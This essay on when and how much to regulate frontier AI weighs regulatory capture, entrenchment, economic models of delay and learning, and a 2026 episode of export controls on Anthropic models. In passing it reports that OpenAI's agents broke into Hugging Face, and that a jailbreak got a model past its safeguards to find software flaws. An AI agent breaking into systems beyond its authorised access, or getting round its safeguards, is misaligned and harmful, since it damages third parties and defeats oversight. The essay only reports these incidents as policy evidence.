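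This reduces the value of Amodei's forecasts much more than the value of facts that others can check. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and outside investigators examined what happened. A test that another laboratory can repeat gives the same result no matter who benefits.

Knowing the motives of those who helped write a draft law can also help legislators decide which parts to examine. If Anthropic helped write it, they should examine the thresholds, the treatment of open models, and who chooses the auditors, because Anthropic could gain from these at the public's expense. If Meta or Leading the Future helped, they should look for exemptions, weak penalties, and clauses that cancel state laws without replacing them.

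Those who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture also have financial interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in AI companies, and Meta would save money if no state could regulate its models. A company would probably call a costly rule unnecessary whether or not that were true, so by the same reasoning its assurance should barely lower anyone's estimate of the danger.

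## Regulating early or waiting

Legislators who can't rely on either side's word about the danger may prefer to wait for better evidence before making a rule. The entrenchment and capture arguments against regulation support opposite conclusions about waiting. If governments seldom repeal rules, a mistaken rule will last, so legislators should wait until they know more. But if an industry gains political power as it grows, it may later be able to block any rule it dislikes, so legislators should act early.

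"Delay" can also mean either delaying regulation, which leaves companies free to carry on, or delaying the technology, which usually requires a rule. Economists have argued for each.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people have to know about them and still be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but don't know what needs changing. By the time they do, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted by the writer Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

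One of Collingridge's examples was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. The commission could hardly have proposed rules about smog or traffic jams, and by the time those problems were obvious, whole cities depended on cars.

The dilemma favours neither early nor late regulation. Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct once people discover a mistake. This answer gets less attention than the dilemma. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that researchers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage deeply with his thinking.

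His advice applies to rules as well as technologies. A licensing agency for frontier models would also be hard to change once it had staff, procedures and licence holders. A legislature therefore has to weigh the risk that the technology becomes hard to change against the risk that the rule does.

### Pindyck's two irreversibilities

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this comparison mathematically for environmental policy in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, a 1998 working paper published in a journal in 2000. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a policy if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Pindyck objects that a government can usually act later instead, and that two things may be impossible to undo.

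- **Sunk policy costs.** If a power company installs equipment to prevent acid rain, and acid rain turns out to matter little, the company can't get its money back. This is a reason to wait.
- **Lasting damage.** Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years after emissions stop. This is a reason to act early.

In his first numerical example, an industry emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and stopping it would cost $2 billion. Each ton does $20 of damage for every year it remains, and 2 percent of the pollutant disappears each year. The interest rate is 4 percent. If the damage per ton were certain to stay the same, his formula implies that stopping would be worthwhile at anything above $16. But suppose the damage per ton varies unpredictably, typically by about 20 percent a year. The government should then wait until it reaches

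θ* = θ₀ × γ/(γ − 1),

where θ₀ is the ordinary break-even point of $16 and γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. Here γ is 2, so the government should wait until the damage reaches $32. At $20, ordinary analysis would recommend stopping the pollution now, while Pindyck's recommends waiting. If the damage per ton later falls, the government will be glad it didn't spend the $2 billion, and if it rises, the government can still act.

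Lasting damage weakens the case for waiting. If the pollutant never disappeared, the same formula would give about $21 instead of $32. But in all of Pindyck's models, more uncertainty means a longer wait. He acknowledges that this result depends on policies being irreversible, and that assuming complete irreversibility may be extreme. He also cites earlier work by the economist Charles Kolstad in which uncertainty could justify either more or less pollution at first if some of a policy's costs were sunk. If no costs were sunk, faster learning was a reason to pollute less at first.

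An AI rule has sunk costs too, such as the testing departments that developers build to comply with it. If nobody repeals an unneeded rule, its future costs are effectively sunk as well. But waiting can also be irreversible, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded its weights.

Pindyck's case for waiting is weaker for frontier AI for two reasons. The pollution he considers builds up slowly, so a year's delay adds only a year's damage, whereas someone who misuses a powerful model might do enormous damage in a week. He also assumes that the government can act whenever it chooses, but a legislature facing a powerful industry may not be able to.

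### Learning before release or through use

Waiting helps little unless someone learns something in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) examines how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that improves faster than the old one but might turn out to have disastrous uses.

In their numerical example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of having such uses, and if it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries that have adopted the technology by then can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that the technology has such uses, to about 8 percent after 20 years. Industries should therefore adopt it gradually, starting with those where it could do the least harm. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and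 almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

In this model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when people misuse it, and because its benefits keep growing for so long that a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. But if the possible damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman argue that unregulated companies would adopt a new technology that could cause a disaster too quickly, because they would bear only part of the damage. They suggest taxing its use, or banning it in the industries where it could do the most damage until a disaster looks unlikely. A government would have to regulate early to delay adoption in this way.

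The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the numbers behind them are. Their recommendation also depends on the assumption that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning". In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he asks what changes if people discover harms only by using AI.

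Suppose a new use of AI brings society benefits worth 12 a year, but there is a one-in-four chance that it also does harm worth 50 a year. The expected harm is 12.5 a year, so if society would learn nothing from using it, society should not adopt it. But suppose that using it everywhere for a year reveals whether it is harmful. The expected loss in the first year is 0.5. If the technology is harmful, society stops using it, and if it is safe, society gains 12 in the second year. The expected result over two years is −0.5 + 0.75 × 12 = 8.5, so trying it is worthwhile.

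If society can't stop using the technology once it is adopted, trying it everywhere loses 0.5 in both years. A partial trial may still be worthwhile. Suppose society adopts the technology in half the economy, which gives a 50 percent chance of detecting any harm. If no harm appears, society adopts it everywhere, and if harm appears, society must keep using it in that half. Gans's formula gives an average gain of about 1.6, which is better than adopting it everywhere at once or not at all.

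Gans concludes that learning through use is a reason to adopt AI faster when society can reverse the decision. When it can't, a government otherwise inclined to adopt AI should be more cautious, while one inclined to reject it may have a reason to try some. His conclusion is compatible with Acemoglu and Lensman's because the two rest on different assumptions.

The better assumption depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Researchers cannot learn in a laboratory how a million pupils will behave when they all have a chatbot, but they can test there whether a model finds flaws in software or gives useful advice on making a pathogen. Rules for frontier AI mostly concern dangers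 of this second kind, which are also the hardest to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions therefore fit frontier rules better, although tests before release can miss abilities that users discover later.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) proposes a compromise in which a regulator would either approve a model at once or require a trial with a limited number of users. After the trial, the regulator would allow full release or withdraw the model. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has let firms test new financial products on small groups of customers since 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have adopted the approach. The paper argues that taxes on harm would work less well, because developers may expect less harm than the rest of society does and the regulator can't observe developers' expectations.

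Their model assumes that officials can undo the trial release. This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers, but not for one whose weights anyone can copy. Their scheme is also a form of licensing, which is the kind of rule most exposed to entrenchment and capture.

### Callander's race

Gans assumes that a single public-spirited planner decides how fast society adopts AI, and he leaves out the danger that AI concentrates economic and political power. Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford, focuses on that danger in *Regulating AI* (2025). He describes a race in which policymakers try to learn what rules AI needs before the industry becomes strong enough to block them. His argument depends on three assumptions.

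1. People learn about AI's harms mainly by using it, so they can't learn much unless the industry grows.
2. As the industry grows, it gains political power.
3. It uses that power to obtain rules that suit it or to block rules that don't.

Gans treats adoption as either reversible or irreversible. Callander treats it as reversible at first but less so as the industry grows, so policymakers might learn which rule they need only after they have lost the power to pass it.

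In Callander's account, an industry's political power depends not only on its sales but also on how many voters work in it or for the businesses around it, where those voters live, how much the public sympathises with it, and how much money it can spend. Frontier developers have a lot of money but few employees, and the public is worried about their products. They could gain supporters as more businesses depend on their models, because a hospital that uses a model every day might also oppose a rule that would interrupt that use.

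Callander also thinks politics can lock in the technology of the companies that arrive first. Suppose the leading developers all build one kind of model, and a newcomer has a different design that might be safer. The established companies could lobby for a technical standard that suits their design, such as a compulsory test that the newcomer's system can't take. If the newcomer expects this, it copies the established design, and nobody finds out whether its original design was better. An industry can also stick with an early design because it has become good at making it, but then society benefits from the skill. Callander sees no such benefit when companies use politics to protect a design.

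Supporters of early regulation also face this difficulty. If officials write detailed standards while a few companies have nearly all the expertise, the standards will probably fit those companies' models. Acting early may prevent an industry from blocking rules, but it could also write the industry's first design into law.

Callander suggests two remedies. One is to give an independent agency authority over AI before the industry is strong, which would make it harder for companies to turn market power into political power. In the United States, taking away the agency's powers would usually require 60 votes in the Senate. Congress could create a new agency or use an existing one, but it would need to choose in advance so that companies can't look for the friendliest regulator. Callander asks how different finance would be if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before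 the misconduct of the 2000s instead of afterwards. He accepts that companies might still capture the agency.

His other remedy is to limit the kinds of market power that bring political power. AI companies could still grow large, but the government might keep the richest parts of the industry separate from the parts that employ many people and have the public's sympathy. For example, it might stop the developers of the largest models from owning the tutoring and healthcare businesses that use them. Ideally, the separate companies would lobby against one another and, by doing so, tell officials things about the technology that a united industry would keep to itself.

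Callander presents no formal model or statistical test for these arguments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is only an illustration, as is his main example of the danger, the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. The record for AI is mixed. Colorado's legislators replaced their AI law after heavy lobbying, but the companies that spent the most on the 2026 elections did not obviously do better in them.

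An industry's power may not grow steadily. A disaster can quickly turn the public against a company, as thalidomide did before Congress tightened American drug law in 1962. A legislature that has lost the power to regulate may therefore regain it after a disaster, but too late to prevent the harm that disaster caused.

The independent agency also brings back the problem of entrenchment, because the 60-vote hurdle that would protect it from AI companies would also make its mistakes harder to correct. The risk is smaller if Congress creates the agency early but lets the agency write detailed rules once it knows more, since Congress would not be writing its own first guesses into statute. But an agency with staff and little to do may look for work, as in Ball's story about the California office.

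### A two-period example

A simple example with two periods shows how the two arguments affect the timing of a rule. The rule costs society 4 units in each period it is in force. There is a 20 percent chance that the danger is real, in which case it will cost 50 units in period two unless the rule is in force then. Legislators learn whether the danger is real at the end of period one. If they have passed the rule and it proves unnecessary, they repeal it with probability q. If they have waited and the rule proves necessary, they pass it in time with probability r. The total costs over both periods are as follows.

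| | Danger is real (20 percent) | Danger is not real (80 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 8 | 4 if they repeal the rule, 8 if they don't |
| Wait | 4 if they pass the rule in time, 50 if they don't | 0 |

The expected cost of acting now is the 4 paid in period one, plus the cost of keeping the rule in period two when it is needed or when repeal fails:

4 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 4(1 − q) = 4.8 + 3.2(1 − q).

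The expected cost of waiting is

0.2 × [4r + 50(1 − r)] = 10 − 9.2r.

If legislators never repeal an unneeded rule, q is 0 and acting now carries a loss of 8, so waiting is better whenever r is above about 0.22. If they always repeal such a rule, q is 1 and the loss from acting now falls to 4.8, so waiting is better only when r is above about 0.57. Entrenchment therefore favours delay, because it lowers the chance of late action needed to make waiting worthwhile.

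Industry power weakens the case for waiting because it lowers r, the probability that legislators can pass a needed rule later. Suppose that they never repeal unneeded rules, so that acting now has an expected loss of 8. If the industry stays weak and r is 0.7, waiting is better, with an expected loss of 3.56. If the industry grows strong enough to cut r to 0.15, the expected loss from waiting rises to 8.62, and acting now is better even though the rule is permanent.

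Someone who believes in both entrenchment and capture therefore can't use entrenchment alone to justify waiting. The same obstacles may also affect both probabilities, since passing a rule and repealing one both take 60 votes in the Senate. If q and r are equal, waiting has the lower expected loss when both are above one-third.

Never making the rule leads to an average loss of 10, compared with a loss of 8 from a permanent rule. With these numbers, entrenchment is a reason to postpone the rule but not to reject it for good. This conclusion depends heavily on the chance of danger. If the chance is 10 percent instead of 20, the average loss from never making the rule falls to 5, while the loss from a permanent rule is still 8. Waiting then leads to a smaller loss than a permanent rule for any value of r. If the chance is 40 percent, waiting is better only if r is above about 0.65, even when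 legislators never repeal anything.

The example omits several important things, chiefly harm in period one. The rule prevents no harm in that period, so the only advantage of passing it early is that it will already be in force later. Suppose a real danger would also cost 40 in period one unless the rule were in force. Waiting would then cost an extra 0.2 × 40 = 8, and acting now would cost less for every value of q and r.

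The example also assumes that the rule works perfectly, that capture doesn't make the rule worse, and that legislators learn the truth whatever they do. But a reporting rule might help them learn it, while a strict ban could prevent people from discovering whether the technology was safe. Legislators could also pass a milder rule first, which would do less harm if it proved unnecessary.

### How much time there is to learn

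Everything above depends on how long period one lasts. Acemoglu and Lensman's example allows decades for learning, but events in 2026 moved much faster. Amodei asked for binding tests in June and called for a slowdown in September, before Congress had passed any comprehensive law.

Fast progress gives legislators evidence sooner, but it also makes that evidence go out of date faster. If tests show that this year's models can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, that is only weak evidence about next year's. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a year without a disaster is reassuring because the technology either has disastrous uses from the start or never has them. Such a year is less reassuring when each new AI model may bring an ability that no earlier one had.

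Legislatures have not sped up to match the pace of new models. The EU took about eight months just to postpone duties, and Colorado took two years to replace its law. Both took longer than the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November, which would normally last 60 to 90 days. Several generations of models could appear while a legislature considered the evidence about one.

The two-period example can show the effect of having less time. Suppose that legislators with proof succeed four times in five at repealing an unneeded rule or passing a needed one. If the proof always arrives before period two, the expected loss is 2.64 from waiting and 5.44 from acting now. But suppose the proof has only a 30 percent chance of arriving in time, and legislators without it leave the law as it is. The chance of correcting either mistake then falls to 0.24, and the expected loss rises to 7.79 from waiting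 and 7.23 from acting now. Acting now has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of proof arriving in time is below about 42 percent.

Having less time is also a drawback for early rules, because legislators are less likely to discover that a rule is unnecessary. Acting now is still better in this case because a missing rule could lead to a harm of 50, while an unneeded rule imposes a burden of only 4 a period. Faster progress favours early action here only because the possible harm is so much larger than the burden of the rule.

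Faster progress also makes detailed rules go out of date sooner, as OpenAI's o1-mini showed for thresholds based on training computation. Technology often develops faster than the laws that govern it, which Winter and Bullock call the "pacing problem" in *Radical Optionality*. They argue that anyone who thinks AI could transform society should support radical efforts to keep the government's options open.

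A government could also gain time by slowing developers down. But that would require a rule or an agreement between competitors, so the government would have to act before it had the evidence it was waiting for.

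## Whether the best amount of regulation is zero

A legislature can regulate less by waiting, or by acting now but demanding less, for example by requiring incident reports instead of licences. The argument against regulating frontier AI has to rule out the milder rules as well, and its first two premises don't. If companies capture regulators and nobody re-examines old rules, regulation will do less good than its supporters hope, and a sensible legislature will want less of it. But it should want none only if even the most useful and least burdensome rule would do more harm than good.

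Few people have made this exact point about AI, though some come close. In 2023 Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* answered critics who saw every safety rule as capture. Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) argued against AI regulation on the website LessWrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, commented there that governments had to try regulating AI despite regulation's poor record, because "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most tasks.) He compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it.

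The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that captured rules could increase the danger. They might help a government become totalitarian, or put officials in charge of aligning AI when companies would have done it better. He added that people who expect disaster should be wary of drastic measures, since their best hope is that their prediction is wrong. Kokotajlo shared some of this worry. He didn't want more AI regulation in general, and he feared that the proposals then popular would restrain everyone except the big companies. At a minimum, he wanted developers to be required to tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they believe those systems are safe.

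The two men disagree mainly about how much of a rule's benefit would survive capture.

### A worked example

Let s be the strictness of regulation. Suppose it brings the public a benefit of 20s − s², so that each added unit of strictness helps less than the one before, and that it costs 4s. Capture destroys a share k of the benefit but leaves the cost unchanged. The net gain is

(1 − k)(20s − s²) − 4s.

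Another unit is worth adding as long as its benefit, (1 − k)(20 − 2s), exceeds its cost of 4. The best strictness is therefore

s = 10 − 2/(1 − k),

or zero if this comes out negative.

| Share of benefit lost to capture (k) | Best strictness | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

When capture destroys half the benefit of regulation, the best level of strictness falls by only a quarter. The net gain falls by more than 70 percent, but some regulation is still better than none.

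The example can include rule entrenchment as an extra cost. If outdated rules add 2s to the cost, the best strictness at k = 0.5 falls from 6 to 4, and it reaches zero at k = 0.7 instead of 0.8.

Zero can also be best when capture is milder. Suppose regulation has a set-up cost, such as the cost of building an agency, that is the same however strict the rules are. At k = 0.5 the net gain is 18, so any set-up cost above 18 makes zero best. Without capture, a set-up cost of up to 64 would have been justified. Capture therefore makes expensive institutions, such as a licensing agency with offices, technical staff and an appeals process, hard to justify before cheap ones, such as a duty to send incident reports to an existing office.

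Strictness also may not stay where legislators set it. At k = 0.5 the net gain is 6s − s²/2, which falls to zero at a strictness of 12. If legislators choose 6 but officials gradually raise it to 14, the public has a net loss of 14. Someone who expected this would be right to prefer zero. David Sacks's fear that voluntary vetting would become mandatory is about this kind of increase, as is Dean Ball's story about the California office. The evidence that this happens with AI laws is weak so far, since legislators have more often softened them than extended them.

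The example also depends on legislators adopting the most useful measures first. If lobbyists choose the order, the first rule might cost a great deal and prevent little harm. That would be a good reason to reject the rule, but it wouldn't show that no better rule was available.

### Rules that make things worse

A captured rule can be worse than a useless expense, because some rules do the opposite of what legislators intended. Winter and Bullock, who want governments to prepare for transformative AI, concede that governments have often struggled to regulate new technologies in a way that does more good than harm. They point to nuclear power, which regulation kept expensive. People continued to breathe polluted air from other fuels as a result, which probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths.

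The online essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* imagines how this could happen with AI. A small group wants computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work. The agency refuses without explanation, but it approves large requests from AI companies and defence contractors, probably because officials regard those firms as national assets. A rule like this would hold back safety research while the most powerful developers carried on. The story is fiction, but organisations that officials already know often do find it easier to satisfy them.

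In the worked example, a harmful rule has a k above 1. Suppose capture has a three-in-four chance of destroying 40 percent of the benefit (k = 0.4) and a one-in-four chance of making the rule do as much harm as it should have done good (k = 2). The average k is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.8, so zero is best even though the rule would probably have helped. Ngo's objection is strongest here, because a modest chance of serious harm can outweigh a likely benefit.

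This assumes that legislators are stuck with the rule. If they could repeal it as soon as the harm appeared, they would lose much less by trying it. Ball, who calls himself a regulation sceptic but takes the risks of AI seriously, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his big concern was that society would lock itself into an inferior arrangement.

When a rule does harm, strengthening it may be better than repealing it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* uses a mathematical model in which one company builds a general-purpose AI and another adapts it to a particular use. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety investment for either or both. A weak minimum that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe, because the first company can cut its own safety work and leave it to the second. But a stronger minimum that covers both can improve safety.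 Zero regulation might therefore be better than a little but worse than a moderate amount.

### The nirvana fallacy

Anyone who says that zero is best is comparing regulation with whatever would happen without it. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz explained how such comparisons go wrong. His fellow economist Kenneth Arrow had argued that free markets would invest too little in invention. Demsetz objected that Arrow was comparing real markets with an ideal that no government could supply. He called this the "nirvana" approach and wanted economists to compare real arrangements with each other.

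Either side of the AI debate can easily commit this fallacy. A supporter of regulation may see that companies ignore some of the harm their models do and conclude that an agency should step in, without asking how a real agency would behave. An opponent may conclude from companies' capture of agencies that governments should leave AI alone, without considering how real courts and companies would behave. Dickinson discusses officials' biases and private aims under the heading "The Nirvana Fallacy", which is a fair criticism of anyone who expects perfect officials, but his own alternative, judges applying general law, must also be assessed by how real judges would behave.

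Flawed regulators have sometimes done a great deal of good. Brookings' *Why do we have government regulations, and how can we improve them?* gives the example of acid rain. In 1990 Congress capped the pollution that causes it and let power plants trade permits to pollute. Acid rain fell by 30 percent, and the programme cost plants about 83 percent less than expected. The Environmental Protection Agency, which ran the programme, and others estimate that its benefits are about 40 times its costs. The agency has an interest in a high estimate, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if the estimate were ten times too high.

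Acid rain was easier to regulate than frontier AI because power plants could install equipment that measured their emissions. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how dangerous a model is. The example therefore shows that capture and political pressure don't always ruin regulation, but they could still ruin the regulation of frontier AI.

### When weak institutions make doing nothing best

In *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003), the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer tried to explain why Americans turned to regulation in the early twentieth century, after relying mostly on lawsuits to control business in the nineteenth. They argued that large companies had learned to escape the courts through better lawyers, political influence and sometimes bribery. They then asked which way of enforcing the law works best when companies can pay to escape any of them.

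In a hypothetical case, a developer can spend $10 million a year on a precaution that removes a 1 percent annual chance of a $2 billion disaster. The precaution prevents an expected $20 million in harm a year, so the public wants the developer to take it.

- **Lawsuits.** The developer expects to pay 1 percent of $2 billion, or $20 million a year, if it skips the precaution, so it should take it. But suppose it could escape judgment after a disaster by spending $500 million. Its expected cost falls to $5 million a year, and it skips the precaution.
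- **Inspection.** An official checks every year and imposes a $15 million fine if the precaution is missing. Escaping this fine would also cost $500 million, so the developer takes the precaution.

Inspection is harder to subvert than a lawsuit because regular checks can work with small fines, and a company would not spend $500 million to avoid a $15 million fine. Lawsuits have to rely on rare, enormous penalties, which give the company much more reason to subvert them. If escaping a penalty costs more than $1 billion, lawsuits work too, and they save the expense of inspecting everyone. If it costs less than $10 million, neither method works, and the public would pay for inspectors and courts and get nothing in return. In that case, the best policy is to do nothing and accept the harm.

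This is the most rigorous case for zero, but Glaeser and Shleifer had in mind mainly countries with very weak legal systems. It fits the United States and the EU poorly, because bribing one's way out of a penalty there is expensive and risky. However, how much a company will spend to escape a rule depends on what it has at stake. A developer would spend far more to overcome a ban on a $10 billion product than to avoid a fine for a missing report. A country with weak institutions may therefore be able to enforce a reporting duty but not to run an honest licensing system.

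The theory also weakens the usual case for preferring courts to regulators. Someone who thinks AI companies can corrupt or intimidate a regulator can't assume the companies would leave judges alone, particularly when a judgment could cost them billions.

### What happens without a statute

Nobody in this debate proposes a world without law. Brookings counts court rulings that set new precedents as a form of regulation. By that definition, zero regulation isn't possible, because injured people will sue and judges will settle the liability questions that legislators leave open. *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine, 2025), a Cato Institute paper, lists questions that state liability law will have to settle, including whether the user or the developer is liable when someone misuses a model, and when an application built on a model becomes a separate product.

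Courts have advantages over agencies. American federal judges serve for life, and few hope for a job at an AI company. But companies can influence the law that judges make. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that a defendant that is often in court can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win. Suppose 20 people sue a developer and five have strong claims. If the developer settles those five and wins the rest, the public record contains 15 rulings in its favour and none against it. Courts also act only when someone can prove who caused the harm, and usually only after it has happened.

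Existing agencies also have powers over AI. Abbott notes that the Federal Trade Commission began examining the competitive effects of AI partnerships and investments in January 2024. Companies can capture an existing agency just as they can a new one, and a president can redirect it. Without an AI statute, agencies also have more freedom to decide how old laws apply to AI, and companies have more reason to influence those decisions.

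Voluntary promises are the part of the baseline that companies control most directly. At the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023, most of the main American developers signed a non-binding agreement to let governments test their models before release, Platformer reported. In *Rules for Robots*, James Broughel welcomed the promises that companies had made to the Biden administration that July, but noted that they left open what kind of testing companies would do and what would count as safe. He is right that a company has its own reasons to fix problems that could damage its finances or reputation, but those reasons are weaker when the people harmed never bought the product. If a company uses a promise it wrote itself to head off a law that would have served the public, the result meets Wei and colleagues' definition of capture.

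### The export controls of June 2026

The baseline also includes whatever the executive branch decides to do with its existing powers. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

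The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to find flaws in software. It said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders check. On 1 July, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls, still without explaining them.

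Ramzanali and Lenhart write that the White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and that the restrictions on OpenAI and Anthropic both ended within weeks after informal negotiations. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the administration had rescinded safety requirements and resisted even voluntary oversight, yet some of its senior economic advisers argued that companies should release frontier models only after showing that they were safe.

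No public evidence shows that a competitor arranged the order or that Anthropic bought its way out of it. But under Carpenter and Moss's standard, anyone alleging capture has to show that policy moved away from the public interest, and nobody outside the negotiations can do that when officials never say what danger they saw or why it had passed. A rival with friends in the White House could ask for a similar order, and a favoured company could have one lifted, without leaving much of a record. Capture is still possible without an AI statute.

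The episode also complicates the advice to rely on existing laws, because export control law is one of them. Dickinson could fairly reply that he is defending contract, tort and criminal law applied by judges, not secret orders, and that he also objects to selective enforcement. Someone who concluded from the episode that presidents have too much power over AI might want Congress to forbid such orders, but that would still require a new statute about AI.

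A statute wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Anthropic asked for a legal process that is transparent and based on technical facts, but a president could keep using export controls alongside it unless Congress prevented it. Companies can influence the statute too. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared privately with lawmakers. It would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports and let companies pay the evaluators who check them. Critics doubted that the government could ever meet the bill's test for blocking a dangerous model. The bill went beyond what Anthropic had advocated in public, and the company has promised to rewrite parts of it.

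### What the opponents defend

Each of the main opponents of AI regulation has an argument that could bring the best amount of new regulation close to zero.

Abbott argues that existing law, including laws on civil rights, antitrust, privacy, labour and health care, already provides most of the protection that new AI rules would offer. A new rule should therefore be credited only with preventing harm that these laws would not. If they already provide three-quarters of the benefit in the worked example, only a quarter is left for new rules, and the best strictness without capture falls from 8 to 2. Zero then becomes best if capture destroys just a fifth of the remaining benefit. The argument is strong where existing law works well, as it may for price fixing, but weaker for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, because no court could then make the company pay for the damage. Abbott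 also says "no, not at this time" only to the question of whether the United States should copy Europe and regulate AI comprehensively, so someone could agree with him and still support a short law on incident reports.

Levine points to opportunity cost, which includes the inventions that never appear. If these hidden losses raise the cost in the example from 4s to 12s, the best strictness is 4 without capture and zero once capture destroys 40 percent of the benefit. But the benefits of regulation can also be hidden, because when a rule prevents a disaster, nobody can identify the people it saved. Levine accepts that not all regulation halts innovation. He thinks that preventing some of the harm from fake pornographic images is worthwhile, and he is most critical of laws that regulate models themselves.

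Broughel, an economist then at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that no option is safe. European rules on genetically modified crops may have delayed golden rice, which provides vitamin A, by as much as ten years, and many people in poor countries may have died as a result. He also warns against "Pascal's mugging", the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 term for using a tiny chance of an enormous loss to justify almost any expense. If a disaster would cost $1,000 trillion, a rule that lowered its probability by one in a million would seem to be worth $1 billion. But nobody can measure a change that small, so an advocate could choose whatever probability made the rule look worthwhile. Broughel would require evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed rule would reduce it.

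Broughel's demand for evidence is reasonable, though it is harder to meet for a danger that has not yet occurred. His table of eight scenarios for advanced AI is less persuasive. He rates "resilience", which relies on markets, as clearly better than prevention in four of them, and says either could be better in the other four. He takes this as support for making resilience the default, but the count doesn't reflect how likely each scenario is or how much is at stake in it. He does accept strict rules for harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and says it would be reasonable to restrict access to software that would probably make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

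Dickinson comes closest to defending zero regulation. He traces a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate, from the printing press through magazines and elevators to AI. He also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central authority can gather the scattered knowledge it would need to plan well. General rules need less of that knowledge, because a law against fraud applies whether the fraudster uses a letter or a chatbot. They should also be harder to capture, since a company gains less from bending a rule that applies to everyone. But general law handles some AI risks much better than others. Courts can punish someone who uses a model to commit fraud, but awarding damages after an epidemic can't undo it. Dickinson himself says that calls for new law are sometimes sensible.

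| Writer | Existing law | New rules for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Abbott | Keep and enforce it | No comprehensive law for now |
| Levine | Use it first | Few, and preferably none on models themselves |
| Broughel | Use it first, but fill gaps | Only with good evidence, but strict if the harm is likely, devastating and irreversible |
| Dickinson | Keep it and let judges adapt it | Almost none, and any change should be general |

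None of the four defends having no rules, and only Dickinson defends almost no new rules as a lasting principle. The others object mostly to broad, hasty or costly regulation. Their arguments are strong against a licensing regime for every AI company, but much weaker against a reporting duty for a handful of developers.

### How much, if not zero

The reply that the best amount of regulation is "not zero" is easy to defend because it claims so little. Both a one-page form that developers fill in after an accident and an international ban on training larger models would satisfy it. A supporter who has shown that some regulation is worthwhile still has to justify each rule separately.

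Supporters often try to set the amount of regulation by the size of the possible disaster. If the stakes in the worked example were ten times higher, the benefit would be ten times larger at every level of strictness, and the best strictness would rise from zero to 9 even if capture destroyed 80 percent of that benefit. High stakes can therefore justify a strict rule that works badly, but not one that doesn't work at all, because its benefit is zero however high the stakes are. If a rule increases the danger, for example by moving development to a less careful company, higher stakes make the rule more harmful.

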